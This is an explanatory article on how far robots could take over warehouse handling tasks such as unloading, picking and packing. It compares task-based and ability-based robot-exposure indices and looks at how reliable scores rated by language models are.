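# Which Physical Tasks Robots Can Take Over: Carrying, Picking, Packing and Other Handling Work

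## Dividing a warehouse job into tasks that can be assessed

Material handling is the moving, storing, sorting and packing of goods between the factory and the shop or household that ordered them. Much of it happens in warehouses, on loading docks and in stockrooms, and people still do a large part of it by hand. Machines have long been taking over parts of this work, starting with conveyor belts and forklifts. Robots, meaning machines that sense their surroundings and act without a person steering them, now carry shelves, lift cartons and pick single products out of bins. How much of the remaining manual work they could take over depends on the task.

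*Hand Laborers and Material Movers*, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, puts this group at 6.9 million jobs in the United States in 2025. Three occupations account for 6.3 million of them.

| Occupation | US jobs, 2025 | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Hand laborers and freight, stock and material movers | 2,940,300 | Loading and unloading trucks, moving goods to and from storage |
| Stockers and order fillers | 2,804,300 | Receiving and shelving goods, collecting customers' orders |
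| Hand packers and packagers | 555,500 | Packing, labelling and checking products |

Not all of these people work in warehouses. Retail employs 35% of the wider group and transportation and warehousing only 22%, so a "stocker" may well be filling supermarket shelves and a "packer" bagging groceries. New workers usually learn the job in a month or less, but they arrive with eyes, hands and some twenty years of practice in handling objects. A robot has only the abilities its builders have managed to give it, so the short training time doesn't mean the work is easy to automate.

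### Why assess tasks and not jobs

A warehouse worker may unload a trailer in the morning, wrap pallets after lunch and spend the last hour looking for a misplaced carton. A robot that unloads trailers well is no help in finding the carton, so a single rating for the whole job would be wrong about one of these tasks. Analysts therefore assess each task, meaning a describable piece of work within a job. Robot exposure is the degree to which robots could do a task, or the tasks that make up a job. It covers only what robots are able to do, so a highly exposed job can go on for years without them. Anthropic, the AI company, applies the same logic to teachers. AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom, so teachers count as less exposed than people who can do their entire job remotely.

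Tasks also recur across jobs. *Advanced robotics and automation*, from the European Union's workplace-safety agency (EU-OSHA), gives the example of lifting, which workers do in medicine, manufacturing and construction. It adds that carrying requires much the same abilities of a robot in any workplace, whereas a robot that sets stitches is used only in surgery. An assessment of carrying in a warehouse is therefore of some use for a hospital, though corridors full of patients are harder for a robot to drive through.

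Task lists usually come from O*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor launched in 1998 and still maintains. According to *Estimating the task content of work* (Bouquet, Bagnoli and Sheffi, 2026), it condenses about 55,000 job titles into roughly 900 occupations and breaks those down into more than 18,000 task statements. The statements fall under about 2,000 "detailed work activities" that different occupations share, such as moving materials or marking objects for identification.

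For hand movers, O*NET OnLine's *Laborers and Freight, Stock, and Material Movers, Hand* has 21 tasks. Among them are these:

- moving freight or stock between storage areas, loading docks and vehicles, by hand or with equipment
- sorting cargo before loading and unloading
- stacking cargo on pallets or boards
- attaching identifying tags to containers
- fitting bracing, padding or straps so that a load does not shift
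- repacking damaged containers
- reading work orders or taking spoken instructions
- shunting on railway lines

The statements on the list vary in breadth. The first covers carrying a carton, pushing a cart and emptying a trailer, which are very different problems for a robot. Railway shunting has its own statement, although few hand movers are likely to have done it. A single score for the first statement would average easy and hard tasks, so an assessor will often have to split it.

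O*NET OnLine's entry for hand packers, *Packers and Packagers, Hand*, is shorter. It lists 12 tasks, including inspecting, weighing and counting products, assembling and padding cartons, filling, sealing and labelling them, and recording what was packed. Even this list includes one task done in shops rather than warehouses, which is taking packages out to customers' vehicles.

A list of tasks does not by itself show how much of the working day each one fills. The database has a partial answer, because its surveys ask workers whether a task is part of their job and, if so, how often they do it, on a seven-step scale from yearly or less to hourly or more. Bouquet and colleagues turn those answers into numbers of workers. They give each step a yearly count (1 for yearly, 260 for daily, 2,080 for hourly) and average over the workers in the occupation. If half do a task daily and half hourly,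 the average is 1,170 times a year. Writing μ for that average and N for the number of people in the occupation, the share π of working time that goes to task k, and the number of full-time workers it would occupy (FTE), are

$$\pi_k = \frac{\mu_k}{\sum_j \mu_j}, \qquad \mathrm{FTE}_k = \pi_k N$$

The formula was applied to about 2.2 million Americans who handle or manage goods inside logistics sites. Moving materials, equipment or supplies took up the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 to 340,000 full-time workers, and the ten largest activities covered 54% of the workforce. The surveys do not record how long a task takes, so the formula treats every occurrence of every task as equally long, and sticking on a label counts as much as clearing a stack of cartons. As a result, the estimate for marking goods for identification is about 122,000 full-time workers, which looks high. The method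 is still better than counting all the tasks in a list as equal, but its results are rough weights, not measured times.

Task scores alone don't show whether a warehouse will need fewer workers. The economist Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, starts from a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that once machines do 90 percent of a job, everyone does the other 10 percent. His example is a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and has more time for the client. Similarly, a warehouse worker who no longer has to walk to the shelf can pick more products in an hour. Whether the site then needs fewer such workers depends on how many orders come in.

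### One order, from the incoming truck to the outgoing one

Suppose a customer orders a bottle of shampoo and a phone cable. The shampoo reached the warehouse some days earlier in a trailer, inside a case, which is a closed carton that usually holds several items. (An item is a single product.)

The first task is unloading. A worker walks into the trailer, takes cases off a wall of cartons and sets them on a conveyor or a pallet, reaching overhead for the top row and bending to the floor for the bottom one. This takes stamina and strength in the arms and back, often in bad conditions. In the surveys behind O*NET OnLine, 66% of hand movers reported working every day in buildings without climate control and 30% in very hot or cold temperatures. The worker also has to judge which carton is holding up its neighbours and notice if one has got wet. O*NET lists the ability to notice such problems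 as "problem sensitivity", defined as recognising that something is wrong or soon will be, whether or not one can solve it.

Transport to the storage area consists mostly of walking or driving a forklift. The worker pushes a cart or pulls a pallet, chooses a route through the aisles and watches for people stepping out of them.

Stowing means placing incoming items into storage. The worker opens the case, stretches or crouches to reach a shelf and makes room among the items already there. Someone also has to decide where the items go. O*NET OnLine lists this as a task for stockers and order fillers, who consider how fast the goods sell, what conditions they need and what the building can hold. At larger sites, software now makes much of this decision, and the worker only has to find a gap of the right size.

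Picking, or taking the ordered items out of storage, begins when an order arrives. The worker reads the order, goes to the shelf, checks that the item is the right one, such as the 250 ml bottle and not the 400 ml one, and takes it. People rarely notice that the hand changes its grip for a smooth bottle, a limp plastic bag or a cable that has slipped under a box, and that it feels when the grip is failing. Engineers call this manipulation, which means grasping, moving, placing or reshaping objects by contact. The German article *Mensch-Roboter-Zusammenarbeit in der Intralogistik* describes picking as a particularly time-consuming and costly part of warehouse work, especially when people do it by hand.

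At the packing bench, a worker folds a carton, puts in the items, pads the gap, seals the carton and labels it. The movements are small and repetitive. In survey answers on O*NET OnLine, 57% of hand packers said they use their hands continually or almost continually, and 52% called exactness extremely important. The worker needs judgement to choose the box, protect anything that might break or leak, and catch wrong or damaged items, since nobody else is likely to look at them before the customer does.

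The finished parcel joins others bound for the same region. Palletising means stacking cases on a pallet so that the load is stable, with heavy cases low, edges overlapping and nothing fragile underneath. Many small parcels go loose into the trailer instead. Loading involves the same lifting as the first stage, but the worker must also fill the space tightly, build a wall that won't collapse under braking, and put in last whatever has to come out first.

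Problems arise between the stages, such as torn labels, empty bins, and bottles that break over the items below them. Bouquet and colleagues identify handling such exceptions, along with picking and sorting, as the work for which warehouses still rely most heavily on people.

### The machines

Five kinds of machine come up again and again in this work.

- A conveyor is a powered belt or row of rollers that carries goods along a fixed path.
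- An automated storage system is a dense rack in which cranes or shuttles put containers away and fetch them back.
- A mobile robot is a robot vehicle that carries shelves, carts, pallets or totes (open plastic bins) around a site.
- A fixed arm stays in one place and handles whatever comes within reach, using a gripper, the tool at its end that touches the goods, with suction cups, jaws or fingers.
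- A humanoid has a roughly human build, with two arms on legs or a wheeled base, so that it can work in spaces laid out for people.

Builders also combine types of robot, for instance by mounting an arm on a mobile base. Each machine takes over a different part of the job. Mobile robots that bring whole shelves to a standing worker eliminate the walking, but the worker still does all the grasping. A plain conveyor senses nothing and is not a robot by most definitions, but it may already do the carrying that someone proposes to give to a robot.

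### Five questions about a trailer full of cartons

Judging whether a robot can take over a task means asking whether a robot has ever done it, in what setting, how fast and with how many failures, at what cost compared with a person, and whether anyone has installed such a robot. A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to another. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can do three-quarters of US physical tasks, mostly in limited settings, but they are cost-competitive (no more expensive than human labour) for 0.3% of job tasks. Unloading cartons from a trailer is a useful test case because robots do it unusually well.

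Stretch, a robot from the American company Boston Dynamics with a mobile base, an arm and a suction gripper, can drive into a trailer and unload the cartons by itself.

The setting needs more careful assessment because a loading dock is only partly structured. Robots do best in a structured setting, a workplace whose layout, objects and traffic are regular enough to rely on. A dock's doors and floors stay the same, but the loads and trailers vary. *Boston Dynamics focuses Stretch Gen 2 on dock uptime* (O'Shei, 2026) lists cartons that shift in transit, stacks that collapse, and trailers that differ in slope and temperature. Stretch has demonstrated that it can unload boxes, but loose tyres, sacks or furniture would need a separate assessment.

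Speed is measured in units per hour, the number of items or cases a worker or machine handles in that time. The French trade site Le Fil Robotique, in *Boston Dynamics a conçu Stretch Gen 2 pour des performances fiables* (2026), reports that the new version of Stretch can move up to 1,000 cases an hour, though the rate depends heavily on the weight of the cases and how regularly they are stacked. It also reports that Stretch robots of all versions have operated for more than 100,000 hours. Customers' robots have unloaded 50 million boxes, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). Dividing boxes by hours gives about 500 an hour, half the top speed. This estimate is crude, because both figures are round, older machines did most of the work, and the hours may include waiting, but it is probably closer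 than the top speed to what a dock manager would see over a month.

Failures are harder to measure. The number of interventions per thousand cases or per trailer shows how often a person must clear a fault or finish what the robot could not. Totals of boxes moved do not show this. O'Shei thinks the robots' vision is now reliable on cardboard boxes and that mechanical wear is one of the hard problems left. When an arm stops deep inside a container, a worker often has to squeeze past the base to reset it. If a worn suction cup then takes hours to service, the saving in labour is lost.

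This is why speed and failures have to be settled before cost. The cost per case includes both the price of the robot and the wages of whoever attends it. Human labor is fairly cheap. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives median pay of $18.38 an hour for hand laborers and material movers in 2025, before the employer's other costs. If a robot needs a person standing by all day, its savings have to cover that person's wage too.

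Firms have bought and installed these robots. Stretch machines now unload about 800,000 cases a week, as Robotics & Automation News reported in December 2026. Another maker, Pickle Robot, has UPS, Ryobi Tools and Yusen Logistics among its customers, according to MIT EECS's *Robots that spare warehouse workers the heavy lifting*. These purchases are decent evidence that the robots are useful, but weaker evidence that they are cheaper than people. A firm may buy one because it cannot find staff to work in a hot trailer, or because hand movers have some of the highest injury rates of any occupation. Pickle's co-founder Paluska does not expect the robots to work alone, because he considers humans, unlike robots, "really good edge-case problem solvers."

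Robot unloading is also still small in scale. All Stretch robots worldwide together unload 800,000 cases a week. At 500 cases an hour, that is 1,600 hours of work, or forty machines each running forty hours a week. The United States alone has 2.9 million hand movers.

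## Scoring tasks by what robots have been shown to do

There is good evidence that Stretch can empty a trailer of cartons, but nobody can examine every task in the economy that closely, so an overall figure requires a quicker method. Legate-Yang and Massenkoff devised one for Anthropic's *What work can robots do?*. They sort physical tasks by how orderly a place must be before a robot can do the work there, then add up the working hours to produce a robot exposure index. They start from what robots can do today because, they write, the pace of progress in robotics is difficult to predict.

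### From 19,000 tasks to one percentage

The index starts with the tasks in O*NET. The Korean reporter 최 (2026) puts their number at about 19,000 in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*. The first step is to separate physical tasks, such as stacking cargo on pallets, from other tasks, such as reading a work order. Only the physical tasks, which take up 46% of working time in the United States, go on to the next step.

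A language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, then gives each physical task one of four levels.

| Level | Where robots can do the task | Example of such a place | Hours per 100 worked in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nowhere yet | None | 12 |
| E1 | Only in a setting built for robots | Factory assembly line | 23 |
| E2 | In a structured human workplace | Warehouse | 10 |
| E3 | In an unstructured setting | Public road | 1 |

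The other 54 hours go to non-physical work. The levels build on each other, since a robot that can move pallets around an ordinary warehouse could also move them in a building designed for the purpose.

The last step turns the levels into a percentage. Each task counts in proportion to the working time it takes up in its occupation, and each occupation in proportion to the number of people employed in it. Let π and N stand for working-time shares and employment, as before, and ℓ for the level of a task. The exposure of occupation i, and of the whole economy, is then

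$$X_i = \sum_k \pi_{ik}\,\mathbf{1}[\ell_{ik} \ge 1], \qquad X = \frac{\sum_i N_i X_i}{\sum_i N_i}$$

The bracketed term equals 1 for a task at E1 or above and 0 for anything else, including all non-physical tasks. Tasks at E1, E2 and E3 make up 34% of working time and 74% of physical work, which Anthropic rounds to "three-quarters" in its headline.

The scores also depend on what counts as a robot. Anthropic counts only autonomous machines, so a task can score low even though another kind of machine already does much of it. The definition leaves out a forklift with a driver, and Intuitive's surgical machines should fall outside it too, because a surgeon steers them. Those machines brought in about $10 billion last year, according to the investor Palihapitiya in *Physical AI* (2026).

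### A job of four tasks

This example uses an invented 40-hour-a-week job in a small warehouse. The levels are plausible guesses and do not come from the index.

| Task | Hours a week | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Moving pallets from the dock to storage | 12 | E2 |
| Stacking cases on pallets | 14 | E1 |
| Repacking damaged cartons | 6 | E0 |
| Reading orders and keeping records | 8 | Not physical |

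If E1 counts, robots could do 26 of the 40 hours, so the job is 65% exposed. If it doesn't, only moving pallets counts as exposed, which takes 12 hours, or 30% of the job. The 26 hours are also 81% of the 32 hours of physical work. One newspaper could therefore correctly report that robots can do 81% of this worker's physical tasks, and another that they can do 30% of the job.

The warehouse could not simply cut 26 hours from the week, either. Damaged cartons turn up while someone is moving or stacking the others, so the six hours of repacking are spread over all five days.

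### Which jobs and workers are most exposed

Driving and warehouse jobs score high on the index. 최 mentions taxi drivers, whose work self-driving technology affects, and people who pack and move goods in warehouses. The share of packing work that robots can do reaches 97%, meaning the rater found that robots could do nearly every packing task in some setting, perhaps a line where identical products arrive one at a time. Packing a shampoo bottle and a phone cable into the same box at an ordinary bench is harder.

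Nursing and general repair score low, partly because the surroundings are untidy but also because today's robots can do little of this work "even in highly controlled environments". Much of it must therefore be at E0. For example, a repairer feeling behind a panel for a loose screw would do better than a robot even in a laboratory.

Stockers are harder to place because a single score has to cover those in both warehouses and supermarkets. A task's level describes what robots can handle, not where a particular stocker works.

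The workers most exposed to robots are more likely than others to be male, less educated and lower paid. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026), which scores occupations by the abilities they require, also finds that exposure falls as wages and educational requirements rise. The agreement between two different methods makes this finding more credible, although both rely on O*NET and would share any errors in it.

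The pattern is reversed for language models. Anthropic's earlier study of the labour market compared the quarter of workers most exposed to them with the 30% who had no measured exposure. The exposed workers earned 47% more on average and were 16 percentage points more likely to be female. Among them, 17.4% had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed workers.

About 80% of working time is exposed to robots, language models or both, according to Anthropic. Robots account for 34 percentage points of this, so the other 46 must be exposed only to language models. The remaining 20 points are exposed to neither. Physical tasks at E0 make up at most 12 of these, so at least 8 must be non-physical work. This fits Anthropic's description of the remainder as either highly interpersonal or dependent on physical skills that robots lack.

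The 80% may combine two meanings of exposure. For robots, exposure means that a machine can do the task. For language models, Anthropic's earlier study used scores from Eloundou and colleagues (2023), who give a task 1 if a language model alone can double the speed of the work, 0.5 if that takes additional software, and 0 otherwise. If the 80% is based on a similar scale, much of it is work that people would still do, but faster.

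### How much depends on E1

About two-thirds of the exposed work is at E1, so the headline depends heavily on whether that level counts.

| Levels counted | Share of all working time | Share of physical work |
|---|---|---|
| E1, E2 and E3 | 34% | 74% |
| E2 and E3 | 11% | 24% |
| E3 only | 1% | 2% |

Leaving out E1 lowers the share of physical work that robots could do from three-quarters to one-quarter. A compromise would be to count E1 tasks at half weight, as Eloundou and colleagues do for tasks that need additional software, which would put the share at 49%.

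A good reason to count E1 is that firms do rebuild workplaces around machines. Symbotic, which sells automated warehouse systems, took in about $2.8 billion through September 2026, according to Palihapitiya. He also describes a disagreement between Elon Musk, who is preparing to mass-produce humanoids, and Travis Kalanick, whose industrial company Atoms recently attracted a $1.7 billion investment. Kalanick thinks humanoids suit "low-scale tasks in human environments" and that industry needs machines built for one job. If Kalanick is right, most automation will take place in settings built for robots, and an index without E1 would miss it.

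But many workplaces can't be rebuilt soon, if at all. A warehouse operator may have a short lease, a low ceiling or a product range that changes every season. The owner of a hospital or a corner shop has even less freedom. Anthropic's qualification about limited settings is easily left out. The headline of 최's article gives the 74% figure without it, although the text explains it further down.

Across the economy, 11% is closer to what robots could do in workplaces as they are, and 34% is closer to what they could do if firms rebuilt those workplaces where necessary. The 11% is probably somewhat low, since some factories are already built for robots.

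Neither total is much help with a particular building. It is more useful to compare the task's level with the site. If stacking cases is at E1 and the site is an ordinary warehouse, the owner would have to clear floor space, fence it off and make the cases arrive in a regular way before the robot could start. The owner should count the cost of any such changes as part of the robot's price. If the task is at E2, a robot should be able to work in the existing aisles.

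### What a demonstration proves

A task scores above E0 if some robot can do it somewhere. A demonstration is good evidence of that, but weak evidence of anything more. Rivière and Denain (2026) warn in *Where Autonomy Works* that a task that looks solved in a demonstration may be brittle in deployment, so they review robots task by task for reliability, speed, cost and "transfer" (the ability to adapt). The E levels partly capture transfer, because a robot has to adapt to cope with unstructured places, but they do not record speed, cost or the number of failures.

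Evidence on how often robots fail is usually weak. Suppose a video shows a robot handling 20 cases in a row without a mistake. If the robot fails with probability p on each case, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)²⁰, which is still about 5% at p = 0.14. By the usual statistical standard, the video therefore rules out only failure rates above 14%. At 500 cases an hour, a robot that failed on 14% of them would need help 70 times an hour. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 cases without a failure, or six hours at that speed. The evidence is weaker still because companies choose which videos to release.

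Figure, a maker of humanoids, tested its robot in 30 unfamiliar homes. According to company results reported by Palihapitiya, adding videos of people to the training data raised the share of tasks the robot fully finished from 9% to 56%. Even the version trained without the videos finished some tasks, and an unfamiliar home is about as unstructured as a setting gets. Whether either version deserves an E3 depends on how often a robot must succeed to count as able to do a task.

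An occupation's score can also mislead because it adds up the abilities of different machines. Robots with cameras and AI can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and checks quality. 최 reports that automating this surrounding work as well would cost about five times as much as a person. Similarly, one machine might fold a carton, another fill it and a third check the contents, and the score for packing would be 97% even if no robot could do two of these things. A small warehouse would have to buy all three machines to replace its one packer.

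The scores can also understate what robots could do. Engineers may never have built a robot for some minor task, such as fitting straps around an odd-shaped load, because there were too few buyers. The task would then score E0, even though it might be fairly easy to automate.

### How far to trust a language model as the rater

Rating 19,000 tasks by hand would be slow and expensive, so researchers use language models. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), an index of exposure to AI rather than robots, prints some of the models' written reasoning. A model breaks the task into subtasks, reviews O*NET's description of the occupation and the retrieved news articles, and then chooses a label. One task, done by pest-control workers, is recording working hours. The model lists steps such as logging into a time-tracking system, notes that nothing about the task is physical, and concludes that AI could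 cut the time by more than half. For a neuropsychology task, the model disregards the articles because they are about career counselling.

(The labels in that index look the same as Anthropic's but mean something else. Its E1 stands for direct exposure to AI, a strong rating. In the robot index, E1 is the weakest rating above zero.)

This reasoning looks sensible enough for office work, but one of its shortcuts would be risky with robots. The model rates one task E0 because most of its subtasks are E0. By the same logic, a task would count as exposed if a robot could do most of its parts. Unloading a trailer would count even if the robot lifted cartons well but couldn't clear a collapsed stack, and a worker would still have to stand by. Any robot index needs a stricter rule for subtasks that must be done before the rest of the work can continue.

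A language model's information about robots also comes only from what people have published. Robot makers announce their successes and seldom write about breakdowns, so a model's scores are more likely to overstate what robots can do than to understate it.

This kind of bias affects the total much more than random mistakes do. Suppose the rater confused E0 and E1 at random for a tenth of the hours at each level. Exposure would lose 2.3 points and gain 1.2, so the total would fall only from 34% to 33% of working time. If instead the rater was consistently generous, and a fifth of the hours at E1 really belonged at E0, exposure would fall to 29% of working time and 64% of physical work. The headline share of physical work would then be about two-thirds instead of three-quarters, which is still large.

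Scores for single occupations are less robust, because there are too few tasks for mistakes to cancel out. If the 12 tasks of hand packers all took equally long, one wrong rating would change the score by 8 percentage points. Small differences between two warehouse occupations therefore mean very little.

Researchers can look for mistakes by having several models rate the same work and checking where the ratings differ. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) ranks pharmacy technicians among the occupations most exposed to AI, along with online merchants and graphic designers. The models' ratings differed more for pharmacy technicians than for any other occupation, and the paper treats the result as a possible anomaly. Agreement is less informative, because models trained on similar texts can make the same mistake. Researchers can also compare new scores with old ones. The *Global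 Automation Atlas*, whose labels for O*NET tasks also come from language models, includes a check against older measures of exposure to robots, though a match proves little if the older measures were wrong.

Comparing the ratings with actual use is a better test. Anthropic could do this for language models because it has records of how people use its model, Claude. Eloundou and colleagues had rated 97% of the tasks in those records as feasible, so their ratings missed very little of what people do with AI. But the test cannot show whether ratings are too generous, because a task may be missing from the records for many reasons other than being infeasible. For example, language models could in theory do 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, while Claude's recorded use covered 33%.

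No common record of this kind exists for robots. Installations are the nearest substitute, and they support a rating above E0 for carton unloading, since customers' machines do it every day. Anthropic reports that jobs more exposed to robots have seen larger declines in wages and employment over the past 50 years. This is only weak evidence for the index, because many other things affected manual work in those decades.

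### Criticism of exposure scores in general

The AI company Cohere (2026) has criticised the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, and much of its criticism also applies to robots. It first objects that the scores describe a language model from early 2023. By one estimate it cites, the gap between that model and current ones is now about 26 percentage points. A robot index will also go out of date, though probably more slowly if robots continue to gain about 2% of the remaining physical work each year.

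Cohere also objects that an American list of occupations does not fit other countries well. This is a fair warning about applying the index to a warehouse in Poland or Japan, where the same job title may cover a different mix of tasks.

Its most serious point for warehouse work is that the scores treat a job as a list of separate tasks and miss the judgement needed to connect them. O*NET mostly doesn't list dealing with exceptions, such as torn labels, as a separate task, so the time people spend on them is counted under picking, packing or moving, and as exposed whenever those tasks are. The index therefore probably overstates how much of a packer's day a robot could take over.

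Anthropic responds to such doubts by saying that exposure is not a forecast. It lists robots' high price and limited capabilities, people's preferences and regulation as barriers to automation. Research on other technologies supports this caution. As Anthropic notes in its earlier study, a well-known attempt to identify jobs that could move abroad found about a quarter of US jobs vulnerable, but most of them still had healthy employment growth a decade later. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers and found that exposure scores explain some of the differences in generative AI adoption, "but far from all". Within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers used it. The gap between exposure and adoption should be wider for robots, because a chatbot costs almost nothing to try, while a robot has to be bought, given floor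 space and maintained.

The earlier study by Anthropic is another reason not to infer job losses from a capability score. It compared two measures of exposure to language models with the US government's employment projections up to 2034. On the measure that included actual use of Claude, projected job growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10-point increase in exposure. The scores of Eloundou and colleagues, which cover only capability, as the robot index does, showed no such relationship.

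## Scoring jobs by the abilities they require

Anthropic's index depends on which robots exist today. The other main approach starts from the abilities a job requires of a person, such as strength or a steady hand, and measures how closely those abilities match what engineers are trying to make robots do. A job can therefore score high before any robot has done it.

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, measured exposure to AI with this approach. Seamans then adapted it to robots with Sebastian Sartor and Neil Thompson of MIT, in *How exposed is work to robotics?*

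### From robot capabilities to a score for each job

Sartor and colleagues used a language model to collect the terms that 78 robotics documents use to classify what robots do, and to merge them into 16 capabilities. Four of these concern manipulation: grasping, fine movements within the hand, using tools, and handling soft or unpredictable objects. Others include moving over ground, planning a route, sensing touch, and working alongside people. The corresponding list for humans is O*NET's 52 abilities, which range from finger dexterity to written expression.

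This gives 832 pairs of a capability and an ability. Another language model rated how closely each pair is related, from 0 (no connection) to 4 (a direct and central connection). It was told to assume that the robot already has the capability, and to ignore cost, reliability and what today's robots can do. It rated every pair 20 times, five times in each of four roles, such as robotics engineer and workplace safety inspector. For example, fine movement within the hand scored 4 for finger dexterity, while flying and swimming scored 0.

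Let r be the average rating of capability c with ability a, divided by 4 so that it lies between 0 and 1. Adding up the 16 capabilities gives the relatedness R of each ability, which can be at most 16. The score S of occupation o is a weighted average of these numbers:

$$R_a = \sum_{c=1}^{16} r_{ca}, \qquad w_{oa} = \frac{\mathrm{IM}_{oa}}{5}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{LV}_{oa}}{7}, \qquad S_o = \frac{\sum_a w_{oa} R_a}{\sum_a w_{oa}}$$

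The weight w measures how much ability a matters in the occupation. It combines two O*NET ratings, the ability's importance (IM, from 1 to 5) and the level the job requires (LV, from 0 to 7). Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps a job from scoring higher merely because it requires more abilities. The last step expresses the scores of all 774 occupations in standard deviations from their mean, so an average occupation scores 0. The scores run from −2.38 to 2.11.

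### Why driving a forklift can outrank lifting by hand

A simplified example with three abilities illustrates the formula. The relatedness figures are real, but the weights are invented. An ability with importance 4 and level 3.5, for instance, would have a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

| Ability | Relatedness R | Weight for a forklift driver | Weight for a hand mover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial orientation (knowing where one is and where other things are) | 11.75 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
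| Manual dexterity | 7.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Static strength (lifting, pushing, pulling) | 3.51 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| **Score S** | | **8.9** | **5.6** |

The forklift driver scores much higher than the mover, although both may move the same goods and need the same dexterity. The difference comes entirely from the driver's need for orientation and the mover's need for strength.

Strength counts for little, even though machines outdid people at lifting long ago, because R is a sum over the 16 capabilities. An ability gets a high total by being connected with many of them. Knowing where things are matters for driving, mapping, route planning and seeing, among others, while few capabilities have much to do with raw strength. The total doesn't measure how easily a machine could supply the ability.

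Stamina has a relatedness of 2.08, even lower than strength. Unloading a hot trailer requires a lot of stamina, which lowers the job's score. But a robot doesn't tire, which is a good reason to buy one for that work. The method therefore probably ranks heavy handling jobs too low.

### Which jobs and industries rank highest

Pile-driver operators rank first, followed by sewing machine operators and hand sewers. Industrial truck and tractor operators, who include forklift drivers, rank sixth, and drivers of heavy trucks seventh. Crane operators and airline pilots are also in the top twenty. Telemarketers and university teachers of subjects such as history and law are at the other end. Hand sewers rank third because of what they do with their hands, but their rank is not evidence that a robot can sew a hem.

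The paper lists only the top twenty and bottom twenty occupations, and hand packers and hand material movers are in neither group. Their job family, transportation and material moving, averages 1.01 standard deviations above the mean. But that family also includes truck drivers and pilots, so the average doesn't show where hand packers and material movers rank.

Ability ratings give a rough idea of how hand movers and hand packers compare. The website Vaview lists ratings for the same abilities. For hand movers, static strength is rated highest, at 72 out of 100, followed by trunk strength, coordination of several limbs, and understanding speech. Weighted by these ratings, the four have an average relatedness of 3.2. For hand packers, the top five are near vision, noticing problems, trunk strength, understanding speech, and manual dexterity, which average 4.6. The mean for all 52 abilities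 is about 4.2. Packers may therefore rank above movers, but this calculation leaves out more than forty abilities, which could reverse the order.

Sartor and colleagues score an industry by averaging the scores of its occupations, weighted by employment. Of 250 industries, logging ranks first, truck transportation second, couriers and express delivery 15th, and warehousing and storage 20th. Truck transportation probably ranks so high because many of its workers are drivers. Warehouses employ forklift drivers too, but also clerks, supervisors and many people who lift and pack by hand.

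The paper finds that ranking 22 job families by exposure to robots gives nearly the reverse of their ranking by exposure to language models, based on an index made with the same ability-based method. The rank correlation is −0.93, where 1 means the two orders are identical and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Construction and extraction is the family most exposed to robots and least exposed to language models. Transportation and material moving scores 1.01 for robots and −0.73 for language models.

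Some of this opposition follows from the method. Both indices use the same O*NET abilities, so a job that consists mostly of physical work will almost automatically score high on one and low on the other. But actual performance supports at least the language-model half of the contrast. Sartor and colleagues compare their results with a study in which experienced workers judged language models' output. The models could complete about 12% of tasks in construction and extraction without a person having to edit the result, and 52% in computing and mathematics.

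### How much the ratings matter

A language model supplied the relatedness ratings, so the paper repeats the exercise with a different model. The two models' ratings of the 832 pairs correlated at 0.81, which is decent but leaves plenty of disagreement. However, the occupation scores that the formula produced from the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.98.

Seven people also rated 50 of the pairs without seeing the model's answers. They ranked the pairs much as the model had, with a rank correlation of 0.81, but rated 82% of them higher than the model did. Seven raters are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that the model's ranking is more trustworthy than the size of its scores.

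The 0.98 is weaker confirmation than it looks, as another test in the paper shows. Sartor and colleagues discarded all the ratings and gave each of O*NET's 19 physical and movement abilities a 1 and every other ability a 0. This version contains no information about robots, yet its ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the full one. Most of the ranking therefore reflects which jobs are physical, so two language models could disagree quite a lot about robots and still produce nearly the same list.

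Including the robot ratings changes the rank of some occupations. Air traffic controllers rank higher because their work requires spatial orientation, while dancers and fitness trainers rank lower because the ratings give little weight to strength and stamina.

Removing capabilities one at a time has a similarly small effect. Removing grasping shifts the average occupation by only 1.5 percentile points, because the other three manipulation capabilities relate to the same manual abilities. Removing all four shifts it by 11.6 points, far more than removing any other group. This fits what happens in the warehouse, where much of the remaining manual work is done with the hands.

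### Patents as an older measure

Before language models could rate tasks, Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, scored jobs by how much the wording of patents overlaps with descriptions of the jobs' tasks. If many robot patents describe loading or welding, jobs with those tasks count as exposed to robots.

Webb applied the method to software and industrial robots and found that occupations with high scores went on to lose employment and wages. This is an advantage over newer indices, whose predictions nobody can check yet. But as Sartor and colleagues point out, the robot patents mostly describe programmed machines that repeat a fixed task in a factory. A score based on those older patents may miss the jobs that a robot could affect if it can pick unfamiliar products out of a mixed bin.

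Even so, the three robot measures broadly agree. Across the 332 occupations that all three cover, the ability-based ranking correlates at 0.79 with Webb's and 0.77 with Anthropic's, and those two correlate at 0.70 with each other. Part of this agreement may arise simply because physical jobs tend to score high on all three.

Dentists, oral surgeons and optometrists score high on the ability-based index but almost zero on Anthropic's. Robotics researchers are working on the precise hand movements and depth perception these jobs require, but robots have rarely been shown doing the work itself. Bank tellers and casino cashiers score higher on Anthropic's index than on the ability-based one, perhaps because machines that count and dispense cash have existed for decades.

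### The 370,000 workers in the most AI-exposed activities

Bouquet and colleagues found that about 370,000 full-time equivalents in US warehouse logistics, or 17% of the workforce, are in the 15% of activities most exposed to AI. This estimate measures exposure to AI, not how many people's work robots can do.

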